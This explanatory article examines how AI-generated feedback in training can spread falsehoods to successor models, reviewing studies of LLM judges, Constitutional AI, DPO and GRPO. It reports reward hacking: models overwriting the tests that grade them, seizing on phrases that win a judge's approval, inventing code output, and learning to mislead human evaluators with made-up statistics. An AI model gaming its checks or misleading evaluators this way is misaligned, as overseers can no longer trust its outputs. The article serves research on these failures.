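# AI-generated feedback as a channel for dishonesty into successor models

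## How one model's judgement trains another

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After that stage it can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through further stages, called post-training. In much of post-training, a person or a program rates the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the better-rated ones more probable. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the rating, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

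Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of them with a model's ratings, in a method it named Constitutional AI, and others have followed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) regard having one generation of models judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed. A successor is a model that has learned partly from an earlier model's outputs or verdicts. The worry is that if the earlier model tends to accept confident falsehoods, its successor will earn reward for producing them and may then become a judge itself.

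### One question on its way through training

Suppose the model in training, known as the policy, is asked whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. It produces two answers. The first is a firm yes, and adds that the Wall is the only human structure visible from there. The second correctly answers no, because the Wall is far too narrow to make out at that distance.

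The pair now goes to a judge, a language model that reads answers and gives verdicts on them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, distinguish judges that see a single answer from those that see two or more, and verdicts given as a score, a ranking or a selection. When a judge compares two answers, their order on the page can sway the result, so a common precaution is to run the comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts disagree. Suppose that the false answer is assured and detailed, there is no reference answer (a known correct answer) to check against, and the judge picks the false answer both times. The resulting preference label records which answer the judge preferred for this prompt, but not the reason.

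The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to turn these labels into a reward. In one, developers use a large collection of labels to train a preference model (or reward model), which gives any single answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents it, the probability that answer A beats answer B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The preference model then scores answers that no judge has read, so if the winning answers in the collection tended to sound assured, an assured tone can raise the score on questions about very different topics.

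The other route uses the judge's verdict directly as the reward. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for eight verdicts on each answer and average them, so an answer with six favourable verdicts gets a reward of 0.75.

The last step is to update the policy. The policy answers many prompts, and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. A single mistaken verdict about the Great Wall changes the policy very little, but it can change a good deal if a thousand verdicts share a bias.

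### Ways of turning a verdict into an update

The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is selected. Developers can show that answer to a user without changing the policy, or they can train the policy on the selected answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests checking whether the scores are useful by training a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen answers and seeing whether the copy trained on the highest-scoring answers does better.

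Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate preference model. Relative to the starting model, it raises the probability of the preferred answer in each labelled pair and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO optimizes the same objective as the longer procedure with a preference model and reinforcement learning. It has since become a standard alternative for models whose parameters are public, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). For the Great Wall pair, DPO would push the policy directly towards the false answer.

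Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* as a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources. The policy writes a group of answers to one question (64 in their experiments), and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives four answers the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the algorithm strengthens the first two answers and weakens the others. If all four receive a 1, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The training signal therefore depends on how the judge scores an answer relative to the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever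 the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning from scores usually includes a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty, a policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls the penalty the usual guard against reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

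Under the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives our two answers equal probability and the judge's reward for the false one is half a point higher, the false answer ends up with a probability of 62% when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.25, and more than 99% when β is 0.1. A heavier penalty makes the increase smaller, but at every setting the false answer becomes more common than it was.

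### Feedback is not copied text

A model's judgement can reach a policy as a score, a preference label or a critique (a written account of an answer's faults). All three differ from the more familiar method of training one model on text written by another. According to Lambert, imitation teaches the policy to reproduce a text word by word, whereas preference training works on whole answers, indicating which is better and which to avoid.

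Shao and colleagues make the same contrast in a single formula that covers all these methods. Each method changes the probability of certain texts by an amount that is multiplied by a coefficient. In plain imitation the coefficient is always 1, so a false sentence in the training text gets full weight. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the reward and may be negative. A judge can therefore make false sentences more common by accepting them, even if it never writes one, and a search of its own outputs for falsehoods would then find nothing.

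A critique can affect the policy through a score or through text that the policy learns to copy. When a judge writes a critique before giving a score, the policy may be trained on the score alone. In Constitutional AI, the model uses the critique to revise its answer. If the model wrongly criticizes the answer for overlooking how visible the Wall is, the revised answer will contain the error, and training on that answer amounts to copying.

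Developers normally use both kinds of training on the same model, and the effects can combine. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on coding tasks in which a model could overwrite the program that tested it. Six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models without that preparation, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. There were far too few models to show that the copied examples made cheating more frequent, though they may have made it more damaging.

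### Mistakes, accepted answers and lies

Suppose the trained policy tells a user that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

A policy that repeats a misconception may have the fact wrong because the misconception was common in the text it learned from. That is an honest mistake that feedback didn't cause. Or the policy may give the answer because the judge rewarded similar answers during training. In that case the reward explains the falsehood, but it doesn't show whether the policy has the right answer stored somewhere. Or the policy may represent the claim as false and assert it anyway, which is what people ordinarily mean by a lie.

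What a language model knows can differ from what it asserts, and developers rely on this. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers. If training can teach a model to know about a falsehood without asserting it, a bad reward could presumably teach it to assert a falsehood while knowing better. To show that this has happened, however, an experimenter needs evidence of what the model represents, such as its answer to the same question when no judge's approval is at stake, or a reading of its internal activations.

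Most experiments on AI feedback compare the policy's answers with reference answers before and after training, so they measure only mistakes and the growth of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Whether those accepted wrong answers should be called dishonest is disputed. One argument for the word is that the training rewards answers for being believed rather than for being right, and misleads the user just as surely as a liar would. Kenton and colleagues list misleading the user, along with sycophancy and bragging, among the behaviours that flawed rewards produce. The argument against the word is that dishonesty ordinarily requires a speaker who believes something else, and a policy whose training has overwritten the correct fact does not meet that condition. This objection seems right, but an accuracy score alone cannot show whether it applies to a given policy.

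### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Every judge makes errors. Their effect on the model being trained depends on whether they lean consistently in one direction and whether training strengthens that lean.

A grader's errors commonly lean in one direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) contrasts language-model judges, which give credit to wrong solutions, with rule-based checkers, which reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite figures for a set of mathematics problems on which a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. One exception in their review is a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

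A small example shows why the direction of a judge's errors matters. A policy gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones contain the phrase "historians agree". Judge R gives the wrong verdict at random, one time in five. Judge S accepts every answer with the phrase and judges all others correctly. Each judge makes about 20 errors. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Training reinforces or discourages each answer according to its reward minus the average reward over all 100.

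| Answers | Number | Average push, judge R | Push, judge S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 20 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 30 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Judge R accepts some wrong answers at random, so the policy can't learn to produce the ones that get through. Over many answers, its errors weaken the training signal, but the signal still favours the truth. By Gupta and Joshi's general formula, random errors multiply the signal by J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected), which here is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Judge S also has a J of 0.6, since it accepts 20 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects no right ones. But judge S rewards the phrase as much as it rewards being right, and the phrase is much easier to learn. Once every answer contains it, judge S accepts everything and the policy learns nothing more about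 the Wall. The two judges do differ at the outset in the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers accepted minus the share correct. On average, this gap is zero for judge R and 20 points for judge S.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison as an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on long decimal sums, adding chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with the word, continued to reason more or less correctly, and stopped improving. When the word was "python", performance collapsed because the model began writing imitation computer code and inventing the output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a perfect checker. The outcome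 depended on how often the word already occurred before training and whether the answers containing it tended to be right.

Egashira and colleagues also varied the direction of the checker's errors. They let it accept wrong sums within a certain distance of the true value, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it turned out worse, so a low error rate before training does not guarantee a good result.

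Random error can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite one model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards randomly reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. They also cite another model that collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, so it is hard to say how general these findings are.

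Asking a judge repeatedly and averaging its verdicts reduces random error but does little for systematic error, because the same phrase wins over the same judge each time. Using different judges helps less than their number suggests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Egashira and colleagues instead used a perfect checker at some training steps. Using it at every tenth step turned the plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the phrase that won over the judge still stayed in the answers, and the policy learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

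## Constitutional AI: a model's labels in place of human ones

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback began as an attempt to fix a problem with human feedback. Anthropic had trained an assistant on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to meet sensitive questions with phrases like "I can't answer that". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would engage with such questions and explain its objections. They kept the human labels for helpfulness, but had a language model supply the harmlessness labels by following a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

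### Critique and revision

The researchers started with an assistant that had been trained only on the helpfulness labels and would help with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest. One prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then gave it an instruction, drawn at random from a set of 16, to identify what was harmful in its answer. It replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given a matching instruction to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing from the set again each time.

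They then took a model that had so far learned only to predict text and trained it to imitate the revised answers. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers from the starting assistant to keep the new model useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate. In a published example about shoplifting, the model wrote in its second revision that stealing is illegal, then criticized that answer for not saying so. In its fourth critique, it wrote that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and its fourth revision left out the point, which all the earlier revisions had included. Even so, preference models trained on human labels scored each round of revisions as less harmful than the last, though also less helpful. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique made almost no difference.

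A bad critique could do little damage here, because almost any rewrite that complies less with the request is less harmful than the original. But when a critique is meant to correct a fact, it has to be right for the rewrite to be an improvement.

### From a choice between answers to a reward

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge, another language model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 further principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one. The resulting label might be 70% for one answer and 30% for the other.

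A preference model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The judge thus supplied all the harm labels, which made up 57% of the total. Reinforcement learning against this preference model produced the final assistant.

Truthfulness has no clear place in this division of labour. Only two of the 16 comparison principles mention honesty, both times alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, and none of the critique instructions mentions accuracy. One critique instruction calls for a less controversial answer, but a true answer may well be controversial. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes Anthropic's human helpfulness labels as recording which answer was more informative and honest. Most of the pressure towards truth therefore seems to have come from people, so the success of Constitutional AI is only weak evidence that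 a model's labels are truthful.

Bai and colleagues also tried letting the judge reason step by step before it chose. This improved its accuracy on test comparisons, but the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 even when the case was unclear. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a label of 99% became 60%. A looser clamp, between 20% and 80%, helped only slightly.

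Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of probability p trains the preference model to score the favoured answer ln(p / (1 − p)) points higher, so clamping a label from 99% to 60% cuts the target lead from 4.6 points to 0.4. The clamp doesn't change which answer is favoured, so if the judge consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, the preference model still learns to score that kind higher. Under a light KL penalty, even a 0.4-point lead can make the favoured answer far more common. Bai and colleagues chose the clamp because the resulting answers looked better to them, and they did not measure its effect on accuracy.

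Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the one trained with AI feedback more harmless than the one trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The older assistant's labels came from workers who had no such instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than the switch to AI feedback.

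When trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The reassurance isn't false, but it spread the way the phrase "historians agree" would under judge S, because the preference model rewarded it regardless of the question. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy answers and found that using many principles made the preference model more robust than using one.

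### The same task with human and with model labels

The assistants in that comparison differed in more than the source of their labels. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that a model does. It then matters how closely the two agree and how any consistent difference affects the policy.

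Lee and colleagues, at Google, isolated the substitution. They used existing collections of human comparisons for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each collection, one preference model learned from the human labels, and another learned from labels that the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 gave to the same kind of pairs. The labelling model saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Both preference models then trained copies of the smallest PaLM 2. Human evaluators ranked the answers, with these results for the first two tasks:

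| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on model labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Policy trained on human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Policy trained on model labels preferred to the one trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between model labels and human labels is statistically significant. On the third task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before training on either. Lee and colleagues estimate that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

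The labelling model agreed with the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries. Two people agree on 73–77% of pairs in the same collection, so the model appears to do as well as another person, but the comparison may overstate its performance because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident. When the smallest PaLM 2 did the labelling, agreement fell to 62.7%, but evaluators still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Labels can evidently improve a policy even when they disagree with people on more than a third of pairs, as one would expect if many of the disagreements are random.

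In another run, on helpful dialogue, the same model was both the judge and the starting policy. This was an early case of self-rewarding training, which others have since taken much further. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

There is little evidence on whether training on model labels leads to more false statements than training on human ones. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details when the policy trained on model labels did not. In one case it gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. They also noticed that the policy trained on model labels wrote less fluently, and that several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked that, which is also an invention, though a less conspicuous one. Annotators ranked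 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written them, and the difference in scores was not significant. The examples of invented detail therefore don't show that training on AI labels leads to more truthful summaries, and a test of 70 examples is too small to show that the two kinds of label are equal.

A more basic limit is that the study measured both the labels and the finished policies against human preference. If people tend to approve confident errors, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will approve those errors too, and the people evaluating the finished policies will count the result as an improvement.

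### Whether human labels teach a model to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this failure directly. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

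For the passages, the researchers trained the policy with two preference models in turn. One was trained on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The other was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind. The researchers had too few human labels for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had observed that people check a program with two or three simple ones.

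They then hired 35 people to evaluate the arguments and 10 students to evaluate the programs, with time limits of 3 and 10 minutes, and paid more for correct verdicts. In all three set-ups, training barely changed how often the model was correct. The evaluators' verdicts changed a good deal:

| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
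| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false-positive rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so both rates are based on the same questions. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

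A later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the results for passages. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found in the code that the policy had received only the opening of each passage during training. In 86–89% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough to settle the question. The preference models had not received the passage at all and scored only the question, the two answers and the argument. Training could therefore improve little besides persuasive style, because in most cases the policy lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward could not depend on whether an argument matched the text.

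Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the preference model. They also switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original set-up. They then withheld part of the passage again while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the whole reason the original policy got worse. The older model or prompts must have contributed.

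Wen and colleagues replied that flawed rewards were part of their design. They argued that real evaluators often can't check a long document in the time they have, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was still unintended because nobody had rewarded or demonstrated deception.

The reply has some force, but it changes what the experiment is about. Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as standard, which would normally mean letting the policy read the text it has to answer questions about. The results for passages show that a reward with no access to the facts can produce arguments that deceive real people, since the evaluators were misled even with the passage in front of them. The results do not measure how often ordinary human feedback makes models misleading, and the one set-up that was retrained with the full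 text moved towards the truth.

The programming result has been challenged less, mainly because nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that the policy could write only 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. But the reward came from two automatic tests, not human labels, so the result is better evidence about incomplete checking than about people as labellers.

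The human baseline is therefore uncertain. Known weaknesses of human judges include a preference for assertive answers and for answers that agree with their own views (sycophancy), and Chandna and colleagues accept that models trained on feedback from users have learned to mislead those users. But neither study provides a figure for judging whether a model's labels are more or less truthful than a person's.

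### Preferences that someone has swapped

A label is also less informative if the person who gave it had no firm reason for it. Psychologists test for this with choice blindness experiments, in which people choose between two things, receive the one they rejected, and often defend it as their own choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of each person's pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

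The experiment only partly supports Wu's conclusion that the labels themselves are unreliable. In ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, and the first choice goes into the data unchanged. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, and 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. The result bears more directly on the explanations people give for their choices, which developers might otherwise use to check the labels.

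The 15 AI judges that Wu tested were better at noticing than the people were. After each judge chose between two answers and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine judges accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The judges had an easier task than the people did, because their own earlier words and both answers were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a letter and no reasons, four judges accepted the false attribution significantly more often. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still noticed almost every time.

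Mild pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the judge's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure doesn't directly apply to training, where normally no one argues with the judge's verdict. But it shows how readily a verdict can follow an opinion in the prompt, and the prompt includes the answer being judged.

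Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by training preference models on human labels with some swapped at random. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. A more sensitive measure, the average margin by which preferred answers outscored rejected ones, halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart did far more damage than swapping the 30% that were easiest. With half the labels swapped, so that they carried no information, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random. The faulty preference model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

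### From comparison labels to rubrics

Developers have since extended AI feedback beyond comparison labels. According to Lambert, they first used AI judges to supply cheap preference labels, later to evaluate finished models, and more recently to provide rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer, such as open-ended writing or advice. A judge's mistakes are also hardest to detect on these tasks.

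The wording of a rubric, like that of a constitution, determines whether truth counts towards the reward. Outsiders can tell how rarely honesty came up only because Bai and colleagues published their principles in full, along with the number of labels from people and from the model. To check a newer assistant in the same way, outsiders would need to see its rubrics and know what share of its reward came from a model and whether the judge had reference answers.

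## Judges that grade facts they do not know

A rubric can tell a judge to reward accuracy, but the judge still needs a way to find out whether an answer is accurate. A question about how to record a two-year telephone lease in a set of accounts is harder than one about the Great Wall, and a judge that can't answer it may be no better able to tell whether an answer is right than the policy it is grading. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the ordinary language-model judge as a function of the answer and whatever context someone supplies with it. If that context lacks the relevant fact, the judge has to rely on what it learned in its own training.

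### Financial questions with expert answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. Financial analysts wrote 80 two-question conversations, with a full worked solution to every question. One question is how a telephone lease affects the accounts for 2023, given the payments due under it. Each question took about an hour to write, solve and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an established test of chatbots.

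Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers using the solution, and marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task the judge graded a single answer as correct or incorrect, and in the other it picked the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer.

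Since the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. They measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both verdicts are equally common, a κ of 0.86 means agreement on 93% of cases and a κ of 0.16 means agreement on 58%. For three of the judges, the results on pairs were as follows (Llama 3.3 comes from Meta and Phi-4 from Microsoft):

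| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | κ with no reference | κ with its own answer as reference | κ with expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

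Without a reference answer, the judges agreed well with people only on questions they could answer themselves. Answering the question first helped a judge when its answer was right, but had no effect or made its grading worse when its answer was wrong.

When the same judge had the expert's solution, its agreement on the questions it gets wrong was nearly as high as on the others, so any extra difficulty in grading those questions can explain only a small part of the drop. The judge could compare an answer with a solution, but without the expert's solution it had nothing reliable to compare the answer with. A smaller part of the drop may come from a judge's leniency towards its own wrong answers, since the judges were also among the models being graded.

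Much of reinforcement learning is closer to grading single answers, where agreement was lower. Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest, while Phi-4's fell from 0.48 to 0.03. A κ of zero means that the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so J, the multiplier in Gupta and Joshi's formula, is also zero. On questions where κ is near zero, the reward carries almost no information about whether an answer is true, though it can still train the policy to sound confident.

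Preference models did no better. Krumdick and colleagues tested five that led a standard ranking. When comparing pairs of answers, some of these models, and some of the judges without a reference, did only about as well as a program that counts the words an answer shares with the expert's solution.

All five judges date from around 2024, and newer models can presumably answer more of these questions. They would give fewer bad verdicts on this test, but the problem would remain in training. GRPO needs answers with differing scores, so developers have reason to choose questions that the policy sometimes gets wrong. A judge of similar ability will often get those questions wrong too.

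### When checking is easier than answering

The usual hope for AI feedback on hard questions is that checking an answer takes less ability than producing one, and in some tasks it clearly does. One puzzle used to test language models gives a logical formula made of many short clauses and asks the model to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. With nine variables there are 512 combinations to search, but a judge can check a proposed solution by reading the clauses once. To check a step in a proof, the judge needs only the earlier lines and the rule that connects them to the step. A claim with a cited page is easy to check if the judge can open the page and find the supporting sentence.

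In each of these cases the answer comes with the material needed to check it, but an answer giving an obscure date does not. If a policy writes that a village bridge opened in 1874, and the judge doesn't know when it opened, the judge can't tell from the answer whether the date is right. It could catch an impossible date but not a plausible wrong one. Checking an answer to a multiple-choice question is usually the same task as answering the question.

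In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how much better a model is at checking answers than at writing them. They trained each model to write an answer, recognize whether an answer has a flaw, and explain the flaw. They trained these three tasks together so that the model could use what it knew for one in the others. To test recognition, they had the model write two answers and kept the one it rated as less likely to be flawed. To test explanation, they had it criticize both answers and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. People decided which criticisms were valid when the task was to summarize part of a text, and a program did so for artificial tasks such as addition.

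The answers kept in this way were generally better than the model's average answer, so the models could tell something about quality that their answers did not already reflect. The exception was a task that a model could not do at all, which fits what Krumdick and colleagues found three years later. The models were better at recognition than explanation on summaries and the logic puzzle, but worse on six-digit addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, this gap did not shrink as models got larger.

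Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that a model may know of a flaw without mentioning it in a critique. For the summaries, they also suggested that a model might recognize the writing style of a labeller whose answers tend to attract criticism, and mark an answer down without finding anything wrong with it. A judge's score can therefore be more accurate than its critique and still be based on worse reasons. A misleading critique of a good answer may also look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

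Splitting a question up does not always make it easier to check, either. In an example from the same work, a proposal for dealing with climate change raises difficult economic questions, whose answers may depend on predictions about the climate.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer who doubts a judge can compare some of its verdicts with labels from experts, and may try to use those few labels to correct a very large number of other verdicts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out the most expert labelling this can save.

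Suppose a share b of a model's answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share p of the correct answers and rejects a share q of the wrong ones. The judge–truth gap is then (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b. To correct for it, the developer averages the judge's verdicts over many answers, then adds the average of expert label minus verdict on a small random sample. The result is right on average, but the small sample limits its precision. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the expert labels, the developer still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as an evaluation without a judge would need for the same precision.

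Under the theorem, if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The developer still needs at least half of the expert labels, however many verdicts they collect from the judge.

If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and a judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, then out of 1,000 answers the judge accepts 640 of the 800 correct ones and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Its verdicts therefore put the model's accuracy at 68%, 12 points too low. The covariance between verdict and truth is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.096, and the variances of truth and verdict are 0.16 and 0.2176, so their squared correlation, ρ², is 0.096² / (0.16 × 0.2176), or about 0.26. With the judge's verdicts, an evaluation that would have taken 1,000 expert labels still takes about 735.

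Saving nearly half the labels requires much more favorable conditions. If the model is right 98% of the time, and the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers in 1,000 but only 20 correct ones, ρ² is 0.49 and about 510 labels are enough.

The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are yes or no, that the developer picks the answers to be labelled at random, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, at least for the standard method of correction. Their assumption that judging is about as hard as the task itself is the most likely to fail. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. In their tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, yes-or-no verdicts always saved less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker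 model.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the judge's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers into the estimate. The theorem assumes that the developer has no reliable outside knowledge of those rates, so it would not apply to a developer who had it. But the rates may differ between models or kinds of question, and checking them still requires expert labels. According to the same paper, most existing evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb.

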